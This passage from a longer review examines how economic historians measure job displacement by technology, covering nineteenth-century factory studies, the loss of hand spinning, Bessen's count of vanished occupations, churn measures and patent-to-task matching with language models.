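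The new tasks took 16% of the time in factories, and the abandoned tasks had taken 3% of the time in hand production. From this fivefold difference, Atack and colleagues infer that the new tasks increased the demand for labour. But the two percentages are shares of very different totals. Suppose an article took 100 hours to make by hand, including 3 hours on the abandoned tasks. The factory would need about 14 hours, and 16% of that is 2.2 hours. For the same quantity of goods, the new tasks therefore added slightly less work than the abandoned tasks had taken, and far less than was saved on the other tasks. This arithmetic is rough because it combines averages from many articles, but the gap between 100 hours and 14 is too large for that to matter.

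Output would have had to rise about sevenfold to keep total hours the same. Atack and colleagues argue that it rose by more, and that the manufacturing workforce therefore grew vastly. The study itself covers only the time needed to produce a fixed quantity, so it can measure displacement but not whether an occupation grew or shrank.

Power-driven machines explain only part of the time saved. *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) compared 4,405 matched sets of tasks and found that the factory versions took 17% as long as the hand versions. Only about 55% of the factory versions used steam or water power, which accounted for between a quarter and a third of the average saving. Dividing the work among more specialised workers accounted for another 16%.

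The lower estimate for power allows for the likelihood that owners mechanised the steps where they expected to save the most time. An expert in the history of technology took the verbs from the task descriptions and judged which activities nineteenth-century machines could perform, without looking at the study, so its results could not influence the judgements. The expert thought machines could do some "cutting" and "sewing" but little or no "overseeing" and "finishing". These judgements are a simple measure of exposure, which is how closely a technology matches the tasks people do.

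The study also includes job titles, which Atack and colleagues used in 2024 to measure skill. Two of them independently matched 1,703 titles to the 1950 codes and agreed on about 94%. In the matched tasks, skilled and white-collar workers did 44% of the work when it was done by hand and 13% in factories. Mechanisation explained about 16% of the loss of skill, and the finer division of labour explained considerably more.

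The study has a survivorship problem too. The agents started with articles that factories were making in the 1890s, so they missed any trade whose product had gone out of use. They also left out bicycles, a popular new product that created jobs, because nobody had ever made them by hand. The study probably overstates the typical saving a little, because the agents looked for the most advanced factories. Its figures imply that manufacturing productivity grew by 1.7 or 1.8% a year over the nineteenth century, compared with a best estimate of 1.5%. The original forms included workers' names and factory addresses, but Congress ordered their destruction, so nobody can trace these workers through later censuses.

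### Hand spinning in Britain

Hand spinning, the making of yarn on a spinning wheel, is the clearest example of what is lost by starting in 1850. It was probably Britain's largest employment outside farming in the eighteenth century. Humphries and Schneider observe that people usually illustrate the effects of technology with handloom weavers, bank tellers and telephone operators. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, they say the weaver and the coal miner are among the tragic heroes of British economic history but the spinner is missing.

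Nobody counted the spinners, but historians can estimate their number from the yarn they must have made:

number of spinners = fibre spun in a year ÷ fibre one spinner could spin in a year.

Historians have evidence on the supply of wool, flax and cotton, and contemporaries recorded how much a spinner could produce. From this, Humphries and Schneider calculated that Britain may have needed more than 500,000 spinners by 1750 if they all worked full-time. Many did not, because they fitted spinning around the harvest and housework, so the estimate depends heavily on the hours assumed. If spinners worked two-thirds of full time on average, making the same amount of yarn would have taken 750,000 people.

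*A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Schneider's summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*, estimates that Britain had 700,000 spinners in about 1770, or 8% of its population. Nearly all were women and children. Craig Muldrew had suggested 10% for England, based on output figures, export values and household budgets. Even Schneider's lower estimate is more than three times the number of English bootmakers in 1851. Leaving spinning out would barely change a sample that counts each occupation once, but would greatly change one that weights occupations by their number of workers.

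Spinning machines spread from about 1770, first in cotton and later in wool and flax. Between 1760 and 1830, output per worker rose more than a hundredfold. With no national unemployment figures, Schneider used more than 200 written sources. An earlier version of the research, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), drew more than 2,200 observations from them. The most useful were surveys of many places at different dates:

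- Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young found work for women widely available, and spinning in more than half of the places he had information about.
- In 1797 Frederick Eden, who studied the poor, covered fewer places and found only a handful where women's work was scarce or seasonal.
- In 1834, 1,563 parishes answered a government inquiry into poor relief. Little or irregular work for women was reported by 34%, and seasonal work by 19%, with some parishes in both groups. Another 14% had no work for women at all.

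Schneider also matched places that appear both in Young's books and in the 1834 inquiry. In the 1770s, more than 40% of them had spinning and only one reported little or irregular work. By 1834 none reported spinning, half reported little or irregular work, and more than a fifth reported seasonal work. Some parishes in the inquiry mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

Because the places are matched, the difference is unlikely to have arisen just from the two surveys covering different areas. But hand spinning didn't carry on as before anywhere, so Schneider has no comparison group like the cities without dial telephones. Humphries and Schneider acknowledge that farms were also reducing their demand for labour. That must have caused some of the shortage of work in 1834. Hardly anyone who was spinning in 1770 was still working in 1834, so the later reports contain little about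 what happened to those spinners. They mostly concern younger women who would have spun if the work had still existed, along with wool and flax spinners who lost it later.

New factory jobs could not have absorbed the spinners. In 1851 the jobs created directly by the new machines employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Factory wages in the 1790s were about twice what hand spinners had usually earned, but the mills were in a few districts and the spinners lived all over the country. Cheap yarn created more work for handloom weavers, who were mostly men in the northern textile districts. Schneider accepts that some women found work elsewhere and that the sources do not show exactly how many became unemployed.

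Many economists and economic historians, including the Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr according to Schneider, doubt that technology has ever caused large, lasting unemployment. They note that people had similar fears in the 1960s, when unemployment in rich countries did not obviously rise, and that there is little quantitative evidence of technological unemployment in the Industrial Revolution. The lack of numbers for the Industrial Revolution is much weaker evidence than the record of the 1960s, because Britain did not collect unemployment statistics during the Industrial Revolution and the people affected were mostly women working at home.

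Other scholars have argued that women chose to leave paid work because they preferred housework or leisure. That may have been true in some better-off families, but it does not fit the parishes where officials reported that there was no work for women. Nor does it fit the role of lost spinning income in rising spending on poor relief, which people at the time widely recognised. The evidence so far makes a large and long-lasting loss of work more likely than not, although its exact size is uncertain. Schneider himself calls the case atypical, because so many people did the work and the machines improved so quickly.

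### Hand textile workers in India

British records also leave out people whom British machines displaced abroad. India was a leading exporter of cotton cloth in the eighteenth century, and in the nineteenth it became a major market for Lancashire's yarn and cloth. A British sample includes the factory jobs that served this market but not the Indian hand workers who lost customers to those factories.

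India's first census to cover most of the country at once was in 1881, after decades of this competition. Historians disagree about how much work had disappeared by then. Amiya Bagchi compared a survey of districts in Bihar from around 1810 with the census of 1901, and concluded that the share of people supported by industry had fallen by more than half. Marika Vicziany replied that the early survey was too unreliable for the comparison. Daniel Thorner found that the share of working men in industry changed little between 1881 and 1931, but his figures start too late to show any earlier collapse.

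Imported yarn competed directly with hand spinners, but handloom weavers could buy it and weave more cheaply. A single total for textile workers could therefore combine a severe loss among spinners, most of whom were women, with a much smaller one among weavers, and so understate the spinners' loss.

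## Drawing the sample and coding what happened to each occupation

After listing past occupations, a researcher chooses which ones to study and records what happened to each. Knowing the outcomes in advance can distort either step. For example, a researcher who defines "disappeared" after seeing the results can produce almost any base rate.

### Choosing cases without knowing their endings

The list of occupations should date from before the technology had much effect, and every occupation on it should stay in the study even if it later merged with another or vanished. The 1950 American census works well for computers, which hardly any employer used then, but it is far too late for steam power.

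If the list is short and the records are digital, the researcher can follow every occupation. Otherwise the simplest method is to draw occupations at random. Random sampling is fair but can miss rare outcomes. If 5% of the occupations on a list became extinct, a sample of 60 would contain three of them on average, but about one sample in twenty would contain none.

A random sample will also consist mostly of small occupations. Handel (2022), in an article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, calculated that the average American occupation had about 206,000 jobs in 2019, while the median had about 54,000. The researcher can therefore divide the list into strata, such as large and small occupations, and draw some from each. Only facts known at the date of the list should define the strata.

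In a study of one technology, it makes sense to oversample occupations highly exposed to it. The exposure scores have to come from descriptions of tasks, as the expert's judgements about nineteenth-century machines did. The sample also needs comparison occupations with low exposure, because occupations shrink for other reasons too. If 30% of highly exposed occupations lost half their jobs and 20% of the others did too, the technology can explain only about 10 of the 30 percentage points, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike.

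### Weighting the cases

Drawing heavily from one group distorts the overall rate unless the researcher corrects for it. The usual correction is inverse-probability weighting. If case *i* had a chance *πᵢ* of entering the sample, its weight is *wᵢ* = 1/*πᵢ*, and the estimated share of all cases that collapsed is

Σ*wᵢyᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*,

where *yᵢ* is 1 for a case that collapsed and 0 for any other.

In an invented example, a list contains 100 occupations, 20 of them highly exposed to a machine. The researcher draws 10 from each group.

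| Group | On the list | Drawn | Chance of selection | Weight | Collapsed in the sample | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed | 20 | 10 | 1/2 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Less exposed | 80 | 10 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Seven of the 20 sampled occupations (35%) collapsed. The weighted estimate for the whole list is (12 + 8)/100, or 20%. That estimate depends heavily on one collapsed occupation from the less exposed group, which represents eight occupations on the list. If the sample had included no collapsed occupations from that group, the estimate would have been 12%, and if it had included two, 28%. A larger sample from the less exposed group would make the estimate steadier.

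Weighting a sample requires knowing each case's chance of selection. Nobody knows how likely each famous example was to become famous, and an occupation that left no record had no chance of being selected. Researchers can sometimes estimate these chances, as Feigenbaum and Gross did when they gave extra weight to telephone operators who resembled the women they could not trace.

Researchers also have to choose whether to count occupations or workers. According to Handel, 15% of American occupations shrank by at least 25% per decade between 1999 and 2018, but those occupations held only 9% of jobs in 1999.

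### Writing the rules and coding the cases

The researcher should write the coding rules at the same time as the list of outcomes. The rules should cover how large a fall in employment counts as a collapse, what to do when the census merges an occupation into a broader category, and what evidence would justify attributing a fall to a machine. Recording the size of the fall and its cause in separate columns helps, because people agree about numbers much more readily than about causes.

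Two people should then code every case without seeing each other's answers. Their raw rate of agreement can be misleading when the outcome is rare. Suppose each coder attributes 10 of 271 disappearances to automation, and they pick the same occupation only six times. They still agree on 97% of the list, because both left most occupations unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

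*κ* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*).

Kappa here is only 0.58 because two people marking 10 occupations each at random would agree on about 93% of the list. The eight occupations the coders disagree on deserve a published explanation.

Some occupations will be impossible to trace. Dropping them without comment is risky, since small and shrinking occupations are probably the most likely to have missing records. Suppose 20 occupations in a sample of 100 can't be traced, and 16 of the other 80 collapsed. The collapse rate is 20% among the traceable occupations, but the rate for the full sample could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the untraceable ones collapsed, to 36%, if all of them did. The researcher should report that range.

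### Bessen's count of 271 occupations

The best-known count of this kind is James Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), which traced what had happened by 2010 to all 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census. Because he used the whole list, his sample included forgotten occupations as well as famous ones. He concluded that only one occupation, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation.

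Bessen used the harmonised codes from IPUMS to find every 1950 occupation that was later renamed or merged into a broader category. He looked at each one rather than treating a missing code as proof that the work had disappeared.

He also distinguished occupations lost to automation from those lost to other causes. Boardinghouse keepers disappeared because demand for their services fell. Demand for telegraph operators fell too, in their case because the telegraph became obsolete. Elevator operators disappeared because a machine took over their work, though people still used elevators.

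Bessen gives no totals for the other causes where he reports the count. Harthorne (2017), in the news site Newser's *Number of US Occupations Automated Since 1950*, wrote that lost demand had eliminated 32 occupations and obsolescence had eliminated five, and credited the business site Quartz. The main Quartz article does not contain those two numbers. They probably come from a chart in a shorter Quartz item, *Since the 1950s, just one profession out of 270 has disappeared*, which breaks down the 1950 occupations by what happened to them. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* repeated Newser's wording, and the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) reprinted the Quartz article. All of these articles rest on one person's coding, though a reader could easily take them for several findings.

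The press articles put the total at 270 occupations, which makes no practical difference. If the breakdown is right, the extinction rate depends almost entirely on the definition:

| Causes included | Occupations | Share of 271 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 1 | 0.4% |
| Automation and obsolete technology | 6 | 2.2% |
| Automation, obsolete technology and lost demand | 38 | 14.0% |

A writer could accurately report that automation eliminated one occupation in sixty years, or that one occupation in seven disappeared.

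The boundaries between the causes are also uncertain. A coder might decide that the clerks who sorted letters on moving trains lost their work because demand for rail mail fell, or because trains had become an obsolete way to carry letters.

Other occupations disappeared without showing up in the census data, because one code could cover several job titles. The index that census clerks used, described in IPUMS's *1950 Occupation Coding Guidelines*, assigned codes to some 25,000 occupation and industry titles. *False Alarmism*, a report by Robert Atkinson and John Wu of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, gives examples of these narrower jobs. In 1939 the makers of phonograph records employed sieve gyrators, who broke up and sifted the shellac. Bowling alleys employed tens of thousands of young men and boys to set up the pins, until a machine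 developed in the 1940s made them unnecessary. The pinsetters are as clear a case of automation as the elevator operators, but they are missing from Bessen's result, presumably because they had no code of their own.

### Adding the occupations that shrank

Bessen also counts an occupation that lost nine-tenths of its workers as a survivor. The figures Handel compiled from the Bureau's surveys include several declines of roughly that size.

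| Occupation | Jobs in 1999 | Jobs in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | 50,820 | 5,160 | −90% |
| Computer operators | 198,500 | 34,700 | −83% |
| Word processors and typists | 271,310 | 53,130 | −80% |
| Prepress technicians | 109,350 | 29,990 | −73% |
| Switchboard operators | 248,570 | 71,600 | −71% |
| Data entry keyers | 520,220 | 174,930 | −66% |

Together these six occupations lost about a million jobs, nine times the number of elevator operators in 1950, but none of them would count as extinct.

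Telephone operators and typesetters were both on the 1950 list, and Bessen mentions that both had declined. Adding them to the elevator operators would raise the count from one to three, or 1.1%. Typists would be harder to add. IPUMS's *Codes and Frequencies* shows that the 1950 classification put them in a single code with stenographers and secretaries, so growth in secretarial work could hide a collapse in typing.

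A complete count of large declines gives a much higher figure. Of the 669 occupations that Handel could follow from 1999 to 2018, just over 80 (about 12%) lost more than 45% of their jobs for any reason, including foreign competition and offshoring. This suggests that a severe decline within two decades was nearly as common as a disappearance from any cause over six decades.

### Why Bessen chose the narrow definition

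Bessen's definition suits his question of whether computers had been destroying jobs overall. He was responding to writers who treated automation as the replacement of a whole job by a machine. He argued that complete automation necessarily removes jobs from an occupation, but partial automation can lower prices so much that demand grows, and employment with it. In the nineteenth century, machines automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose, which required cloth output to grow more than fiftyfold.

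He excluded obsolescence for a similar reason. The car eliminated carriage makers' work but created work building car bodies, and he saw no particular reason to expect such shifts to cause major job losses overall.

These arguments concern the total number of jobs and are much less useful for predicting what happens to workers already in an occupation. A telegraph operator who lost her job to a rival technology was no better off than an elevator operator who lost his to push-button controls. Bessen also accepts that partial automation can shrink an occupation, either because demand does not grow enough or because another occupation takes over the work. For example, desktop publishing let graphic designers set type themselves, and typesetter employment fell.

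For a forecast about AI, it is better to publish all the rates and code the cause of each disappearance separately, so that a reader who thinks obsolescence should count can include it.

### Atkinson and Wu's coding by decade

Atkinson and Wu used the same harmonised 1950 codes but counted jobs instead of extinctions. They compared each occupation from one census to the next between 1850 and 2015, and repeated the exercise for 1950 to 2015 with 2010 codes. Their main measure, which they call churn, is

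*churn* = Σ|*Eᵢ₁* − (1 + *g*)*Eᵢ₀*| / Σ*Eᵢ₀*,

where *Eᵢ₀* and *Eᵢ₁* are the jobs in occupation *i* at the start and end of the decade, and *g* is the growth rate of all jobs. An occupation that grew by 4% while total employment grew by 10% therefore adds 6% of its starting size to churn, although it lost no jobs. Each shift appears twice in the sum, once as one occupation's shortfall and once as another's gain, so churn of 50% means that about a quarter of jobs changed occupation.

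Churn measured with the 1950 codes exceeded 50% in the decades from 1850 to 1870 and stayed above 25% from 1920 to 1980. It then fell to about 20% in the 1980s and 1990s, 14% in the 2000s and 6% from 2010 to 2015. Atkinson and Wu concluded that disruption had reached a historic low.

Much of the early peak came from farming, as settlers opened up the West and the balance between farm owners and hired labourers changed. High churn in those years was often a sign of expansion. The final figure of 6% appears to cover five years, while the earlier figures cover ten. Doubling it gives about 12%, close to the figure for the 2000s. Under the 2010 codes, churn was 46% in the 1960s, 18% in the 2000s and 10% from 2010 to 2015. Doubling the last figure gives 20%, slightly above the 2000s. The long decline since the 1960s remains after this adjustment, but most of the further drop after 2010 disappears.

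A second version of the measure counts a falling occupation only if it lost jobs outright. Its figures are lower, about half as high for some nineteenth-century decades, but the two versions are closely correlated over time (0.92 under the 1950 codes).

Atkinson and Wu also had to decide how to handle gaps in the records. The data include 3,765 college presidents and deans in 1930, none in 1940 and 5,728 in 1950, so they used the midpoint for 1940. The number of decorators and window dressers had grown for decades, then dropped to zero in 1970. They judged that a change of codes was responsible and set the 1960 figure to zero as well, so that the occupation added nothing to churn. This is reasonable for window dressers, but if an occupation really did collapse just as its code disappeared, the same rule would remove the collapse from the data.

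The most subjective step was deciding which gains and losses were due to technology, which Atkinson and Wu call "a judgement call and subject to errors". They attributed 7,000 new car-repair jobs in the 1910s to technology, and the mid-century growth in car repair to higher incomes and suburban life. The number of car mechanics rose from almost none in 1910 to more than 1.8 million in 2000, so counting all of those jobs as created by the car would have greatly increased the job gains attributed to technology.

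Atkinson and Wu give two explanations for the decline in household servants. When setting out their rules, they attribute it to vacuum cleaners and washing machines. When discussing the loss of 452,000 household workers in the 1940s, they attribute part of it to wartime demand for factory workers. Bessen would probably not have called either cause automation, since he treats self-service as a change in who does the work.

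They assumed that trade caused a quarter of manufacturing job losses in the 1980s and half in the 2000s. These assumptions made little difference. Adjusting for trade raised the number of jobs that technology created for every 100 it eliminated from 47 to 51 in the 1980s and from 32 to 33 in the 2000s.

Under this coding, technology directly created fewer jobs than it eliminated in every decade from 1850 to 2010. Atkinson and Wu consider this normal, because a firm would not buy a machine that took as much labour to build as it saved. They argue that most replacement jobs come from the spending that higher productivity makes possible. Bessen, who also used the 1950 codes, counted one occupation automated in sixty years. The two results sound contradictory, but neither supports fears of mass unemployment.

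### Starting from old predictions

Researchers can also start with occupations that someone predicted would decline. This guards against hindsight because the forecaster named each occupation before anyone knew what would happen to it, and the sample includes wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

Handel built such a list from widely cited works on robots and AI. Its 28 occupations include truck drivers, translators, cashiers and radiologists. He compared their growth from 1999 to 2009 with their growth from 2008 to 2018, and with the Bureau's projections to 2029. The 26 occupations with comparable employment figures for 2008 to 2018 grew by 7.5% as a group over that decade, while all jobs grew by 6.6%.

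Four of the 26 (15%) shrank by at least 25%: telemarketers by 51%, computer programmers by 41%, surgeons by 30% and journalists by 28%. The same share of all occupations shrank this fast per decade between 1999 and 2018. The years do not match exactly, so the comparison is rough. Still, readers seem to have learned very little about an occupation's chance of a steep decline from its appearance in a famous warning.

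These four occupations are also poor evidence for the warnings. Handel reports that the Bureau's researchers attributed the loss of telemarketing jobs mostly to do-not-call registers and caller ID, and the loss of programming jobs mostly to offshoring. He thinks robots probably had little to do with the decline in surgeons. Journalism was losing readers and advertising to the internet before AI could write news stories. A coder should therefore record whether the predicted decline happened and whether it happened for the predicted reason.

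The Bureau's own projections were far off for some occupations, such as programmers (projected to fall by 3%) and surgeons (projected to grow by 17%), but came within half a percentage point of the whole group's growth. The period Handel studied ended before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use, so his results test the fears of the 2010s only against that decade's technology.

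### The 37 occupations labelled automatable

The most famous of the warnings, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as fully automatable or not with the technology of the time. According to slides from Technequality, a European research project, the group labelled only the occupations it felt most confident about. That is a sensible way to choose training data for a model, but it does not produce a random sample, so the proportion labelled automatable (37 of 70) does not estimate the share among all occupations.

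Bessen checked the 37 occupations, which include accountants, bank loan officers and couriers, and found that none had been completely automated by 2016. He inferred that either the labels were wrong or substantial economic or technical obstacles had prevented complete automation.

Three years was a short test period. According to Atkinson and Wu, the Otis company developed the self-service elevator in the 1920s. The number of elevator operators kept rising, to 114,473 in 1950, and fell to practically zero only by 1990. Anyone who had checked after three years, or after twenty-five, would have concluded that the self-service elevator was not eliminating operators' jobs, although it is the one clear case in Bessen's count of a technology doing so.

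To grade a prediction fairly, a coder also has to copy down its original claim and deadline first. Frey and Osborne called the jobs "potentially automatable" over "perhaps a decade or two", in the passage quoted in the Technequality slides. ITIF's *Oops* (2022) describes their study as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47% of jobs within 20 years, and assesses it after nine years.

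Researchers disagree about exposure as much as they do about cause. Atkinson and Wu reviewed the 702 occupations in the Oxford study by hand and put at most about 10% of jobs at risk. They thought the study's 47% figure relied too heavily on general task scores, which classed fashion models and barbers as easy to automate.

### Forecasts about clerical work in the 1980s

An older set of predictions allows a longer follow-up. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, reviewed forecasts of what word processors and other office machines would do to American clerical work. Clerical jobs had grown from just under one in ten of all jobs in 1940 to one in five in 1980, despite warnings in the 1960s that computers would eliminate them. The new forecasts differed widely:

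| Forecaster | Clerical jobs covered | Period | Forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief and Duchin | whole economy | 1982–1995 | −1% |
| Drennan | six office industries | 1978–1990 | +34% |
| Roessner | banking | 1980–2000 | −25% |
| Roessner | insurance | 1980–2000 | −39% |

Matthew Drennan mostly extended recent trends. Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin assumed that a word processor would save 80% of a typist's time and create no extra typing. Hunt and Hunt objected that other studies had found savings of 20% to 50%, and that people ask for more drafts when drafts become easy to produce. Leontief and Duchin's model also included no productivity growth except from computers, so it forecast 46% more farm jobs, which nobody expected.

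David Roessner's team combined the opinions of small expert panels with its own estimates of how much time machines would save. It expected that by 2000 every kind of clerical job in banking would need between 39% and 47% of the labour it had needed in 1980. Hunt and Hunt doubted that the effects would be so uniform. Between 1970 and 1978, messengers' share of bank employment had fallen by 60%, while computer operators' share had more than doubled.

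Hunt and Hunt expected clerical jobs to keep growing, but more slowly than other jobs. They called an absolute decline in the foreseeable future "extremely unlikely" and thought it foolish to base policy on the possibility.

Much of the eventual loss came after these forecasts had expired. Handel's list of the 30 occupations that lost the most jobs between 1999 and 2018 includes 12 office occupations, among them typists, file clerks and switchboard operators. Together, these 12 fell from about 2.7 million jobs to under 1 million. Because Handel chose occupations by the size of their losses, the list does not show how office work as a whole fared. Still, grading the forecasts only at their end dates would have missed large losses. Each forecast needs a grade at its deadline and another a decade or two later.

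### What lists of predictions leave out

Hunt and Hunt's review is a particularly good source of cases because they wrote it in 1986, before they could know how the forecasts would turn out. Someone assembling a list of 1980s forecasts today would probably find the ones people still quote, and people may quote them because of how they turned out.

But any list of predictions contains only the jobs that somebody worried about, so it leaves out occupations that declined without warning and those that nobody thought worth mentioning. Forecasters also tend to choose large, familiar occupations. The 26 in Handel's comparison averaged 1.2 million jobs each in 2008, several times the size of a typical occupation, and rapid decline is less common among large occupations than small ones.

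A researcher can use a list of predictions to measure how reliable the warnings were, but not how often technology displaces workers. To measure both, the researcher can take the full list of occupations for the year of the prediction, mark the ones forecasters named, and sample from both the named and unnamed groups. Weighting the sampled cases to account for their chances of selection gives the base rate of displacement across all occupations, and comparing the two groups shows whether the forecasters knew anything beyond that base rate.

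## What the broadest samples show

Bessen followed every occupation on the 1950 list but had to judge for himself why any had disappeared. Software can now apply a single rule to millions of inventions. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) measured how closely new American patents matched the work of each census occupation and compared those matches with changes in employment from 1850 to 2020. Their sample includes patents for famous machines, forgotten ones and presumably many that never found a buyer.

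### Matching patents to tasks

Liu and colleagues collected about 12 million patents issued between 1836 and 2024. The quality of the old texts varied, so they had a large language model summarise what each invention did, what was new about it and how people could have used it in production at the time.

The researchers also needed to know what people in each occupation did, but official descriptions begin only with the 1939 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. They used a second language model, with web search, to list the tasks of every census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010 except 1890, for which no individual data survive. The lists contained 84,393 tasks, about 14 per occupation per decade.

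Software then turned each summary and each task into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Liu and colleagues treated a task as exposed to a patent if the similarity of the pair was in the top 5% for that era. The exposure of a task over 10 or 20 years is

patents similar to the task ÷ all patents issued in those years.

An occupation's mean exposure is the average across its tasks, and its concentration is the variance across them. For example, two occupations might have four tasks each. In the first, 5% of new patents resemble each task. In the second, 20% resemble one task and none resemble the other three. Mean exposure is 5% in both, but only the second has concentrated exposure. Liu and colleagues expected concentration to matter because a tool that takes over one task frees a worker to do more of the others. Automatic switching,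 by contrast, took over most of what a telephone operator did.

Many of the matches are sensible. The refrigerator matched dealers in ice, and an 1883 sewing machine patent matched sewing machine operators, carpet makers and thread makers. But the spindle of a cotton-picking machine matched textile weavers, although the machine replaced field workers. A match also does not distinguish a tool that replaces workers from one that helps them. For example, a calculating machine matched accountants. Liu and colleagues inferred the difference afterwards from whether exposed occupations tended to shrink.

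### How much exposed occupations lost

Their main equation is

log(*Nₜ₊ₕ* / *Nₜ*) = *β* × mean exposure + *γ* × concentration + controls + error,

where *Nₜ* is the number of people in an occupation at one census and *Nₜ₊ₕ* the number 10 or 20 years later. The controls include a separate term for each census year, which removes anything that affected all occupations equally.

Occupations whose mean exposure was one standard deviation higher grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade and 21 to 24 points less over two. Occupations whose exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated grew 6 to 7 points more over a decade. Each of these estimates holds the other measure fixed, but heavily exposed occupations usually have concentrated exposure too. The estimate based on mean exposure alone, 6 to 8 points less growth, is therefore a better guide to a typical exposed occupation.

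That effect is modest compared with the variation between occupations, whose growth over a decade had a standard deviation of about 75%. In the simplest version of the equation, the two measures together accounted for about 2% of the differences in growth within a decade. Exposure therefore has a fairly dependable average effect across thousands of observations, but it would have been a poor predictor of growth in any one occupation.

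Inventors may work hardest on replacing workers who are scarce or expensive, so conditions in an occupation could cause the patents instead of the other way round. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues predicted the patents in each field from earlier breakthroughs in other fields, such as advances in information storage that led to advances in computing, and found that the results barely changed.

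Other checks changed the results more. When Liu and colleagues controlled for how much of each occupation's work was manual or cognitive, the ten-year loss for a given concentration fell from 13 points to about 7, so part of the original estimate reflected the general decline of manual work. The estimated loss also grew with longer follow-up, up to about five decades.

The effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero between 1880 and 1920. Liu and colleagues suggest that the period's machines may have helped workers more than later ones did, that railways and immigration also changed employment, and that the census codes were poor. Factory jobs often had different codes from the craft jobs they replaced. The study is therefore least informative about the nineteenth-century factories that Schneider and Vipond recommend as a guide to AI, and most of its detailed results start in 1910.

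The type of task also affected the result. Exposure of manual tasks to technology was associated with falling employment throughout the period after 1910. Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with rising employment between 1910 and 1970 and falling employment between 1960 and 2020. A forecaster in 1960 with perfect data on the previous fifty years would have expected office technology to keep adding jobs in the occupations it affected. The technology was also changing. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), manual tasks fell from about 88% of the total in 1850 to 60% in 2010, while cognitive tasks rose from about 8% to 36%.

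### Which occupations gained

Liu and colleagues used their estimates to calculate how much of the change in American employment since 1910 could be due to technology. The figures are percentage-point differences in annual growth between groups of occupations.

| Comparison, 1910–2020 | Actual difference | Difference predicted from technology |
|---|---|---|
| Most educated fifth of occupations, compared with the least educated | 3.1 | 1.1 |
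| High-skill occupations, compared with middle-skill manual ones | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Low-skill services, compared with middle-skill manual occupations | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Occupations with the highest share of women, compared with the lowest | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Technology favoured better-educated, better-paid and more female occupations, as Liu and colleagues summarise it, but the third row complicates the point about pay. Low-paid service work also gained on production, transport and construction. The losses were concentrated in the middle, and the pattern had begun by the middle of the century or earlier. (Liu and colleagues expect AI to reverse some of these trends.)

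Liu and colleagues estimated the effect of exposure separately for each decade and applied it to the same decade, so the predictions in the table show how well technology fits the past and are not forecasts. Even so, the fit was loose for some periods. From 1980 to 2020, the predicted gain from technology for the most female occupations was 1.2 points a year, and the actual gain was 0.8.

They also divided workers by age. Over ten years, one standard deviation more exposure reduced the number of young people in an occupation by about 9 points, relative to other occupations. Among people already of working age, it reduced the group aged 16 to 25 by about 2 points, 26 to 45 by 7, and 46 to 65 by 11. This is closer to what happened to the telephone operators, where women over 25 lost most, than to the English bootmakers, where older men stayed and young men stopped joining.

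### Objections from other economists

The *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity* published the study with comments by the economists William Kerr and Christina Patterson. Patterson objected mainly to the task lists. She asked a language model for the tasks of a 1920s telephone operator and got twelve, including plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers. Most were parts of one task, connecting calls. Language models tend to list 10 to 15 tasks for any occupation, whether tollbooth operator or dentist, and Liu and colleagues gave every task equal weight.

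Liu and colleagues think the encouraging result about concentration arose because workers moved their time to tasks that machines had not taken over. Patterson suggested instead that concentrated exposure mostly affected minor tasks, and jobs survived because their core tasks were untouched. If she is right, an occupation that loses its core task has little protection even if its other tasks are safe.

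Lawrence Schmidt, one of Liu's co-authors, replied that a long list may weight tasks automatically, since an important task will appear in several fragments. That would work if the number of fragments matched the time people spent on the task, which is hard to establish for 1880. Dimitris Papanikolaou, another co-author, added that they had found similar results in related work that used official task weights. Neither reply settles why concentrated exposure did less harm.

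Patterson also questioned how the study handles growth within industries. Since 1910, occupations in industries where patenting grew one standard deviation faster had 8 to 11 points more employment growth over a decade. The study applies this estimate equally to everyone in an industry. In the telephone industry, devices that carried calls over longer distances increased demand for the service but did little for operators whom automatic switches had already replaced on local calls. The equation still assigns those operators part of the industry's growth.

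Kerr pointed out that a technology can destroy an occupation without resembling its tasks. Solar panels and batteries threaten coal miners' jobs, but no solar panel patent describes digging coal. He also worried that language models might describe old jobs in today's vocabulary, and recommended having people check the lists. Papanikolaou agreed that validation was important but said that nobody could know for certain which sources the model had drawn on.

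Others at the discussion asked about the delay between patenting and adoption. John Haltiwanger noted that the barcode, patented in 1952, took decades to transform shops. Papanikolaou accepted that patents do not show when employers adopt an invention, but said the alternatives, such as company reports, were imprecise too.

### What happened to the workers

A census count cannot show whether a person who left an exposed occupation found a better job. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) matched patents to tasks and then followed individual American workers. Three of its four authors also worked on the Liu study, so the two projects share some methods and possibly some mistakes.

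An earlier draft, *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, describes the method. Kogan and colleagues used confidential Social Security earnings records from the early 1990s onwards, linked to a government survey that asked people their occupation. They knew each person's occupation before a technology arrived and could follow that person's earnings through any later change of employer or occupation. They compared people in the same occupation whose industries had received different amounts of relevant new technology.

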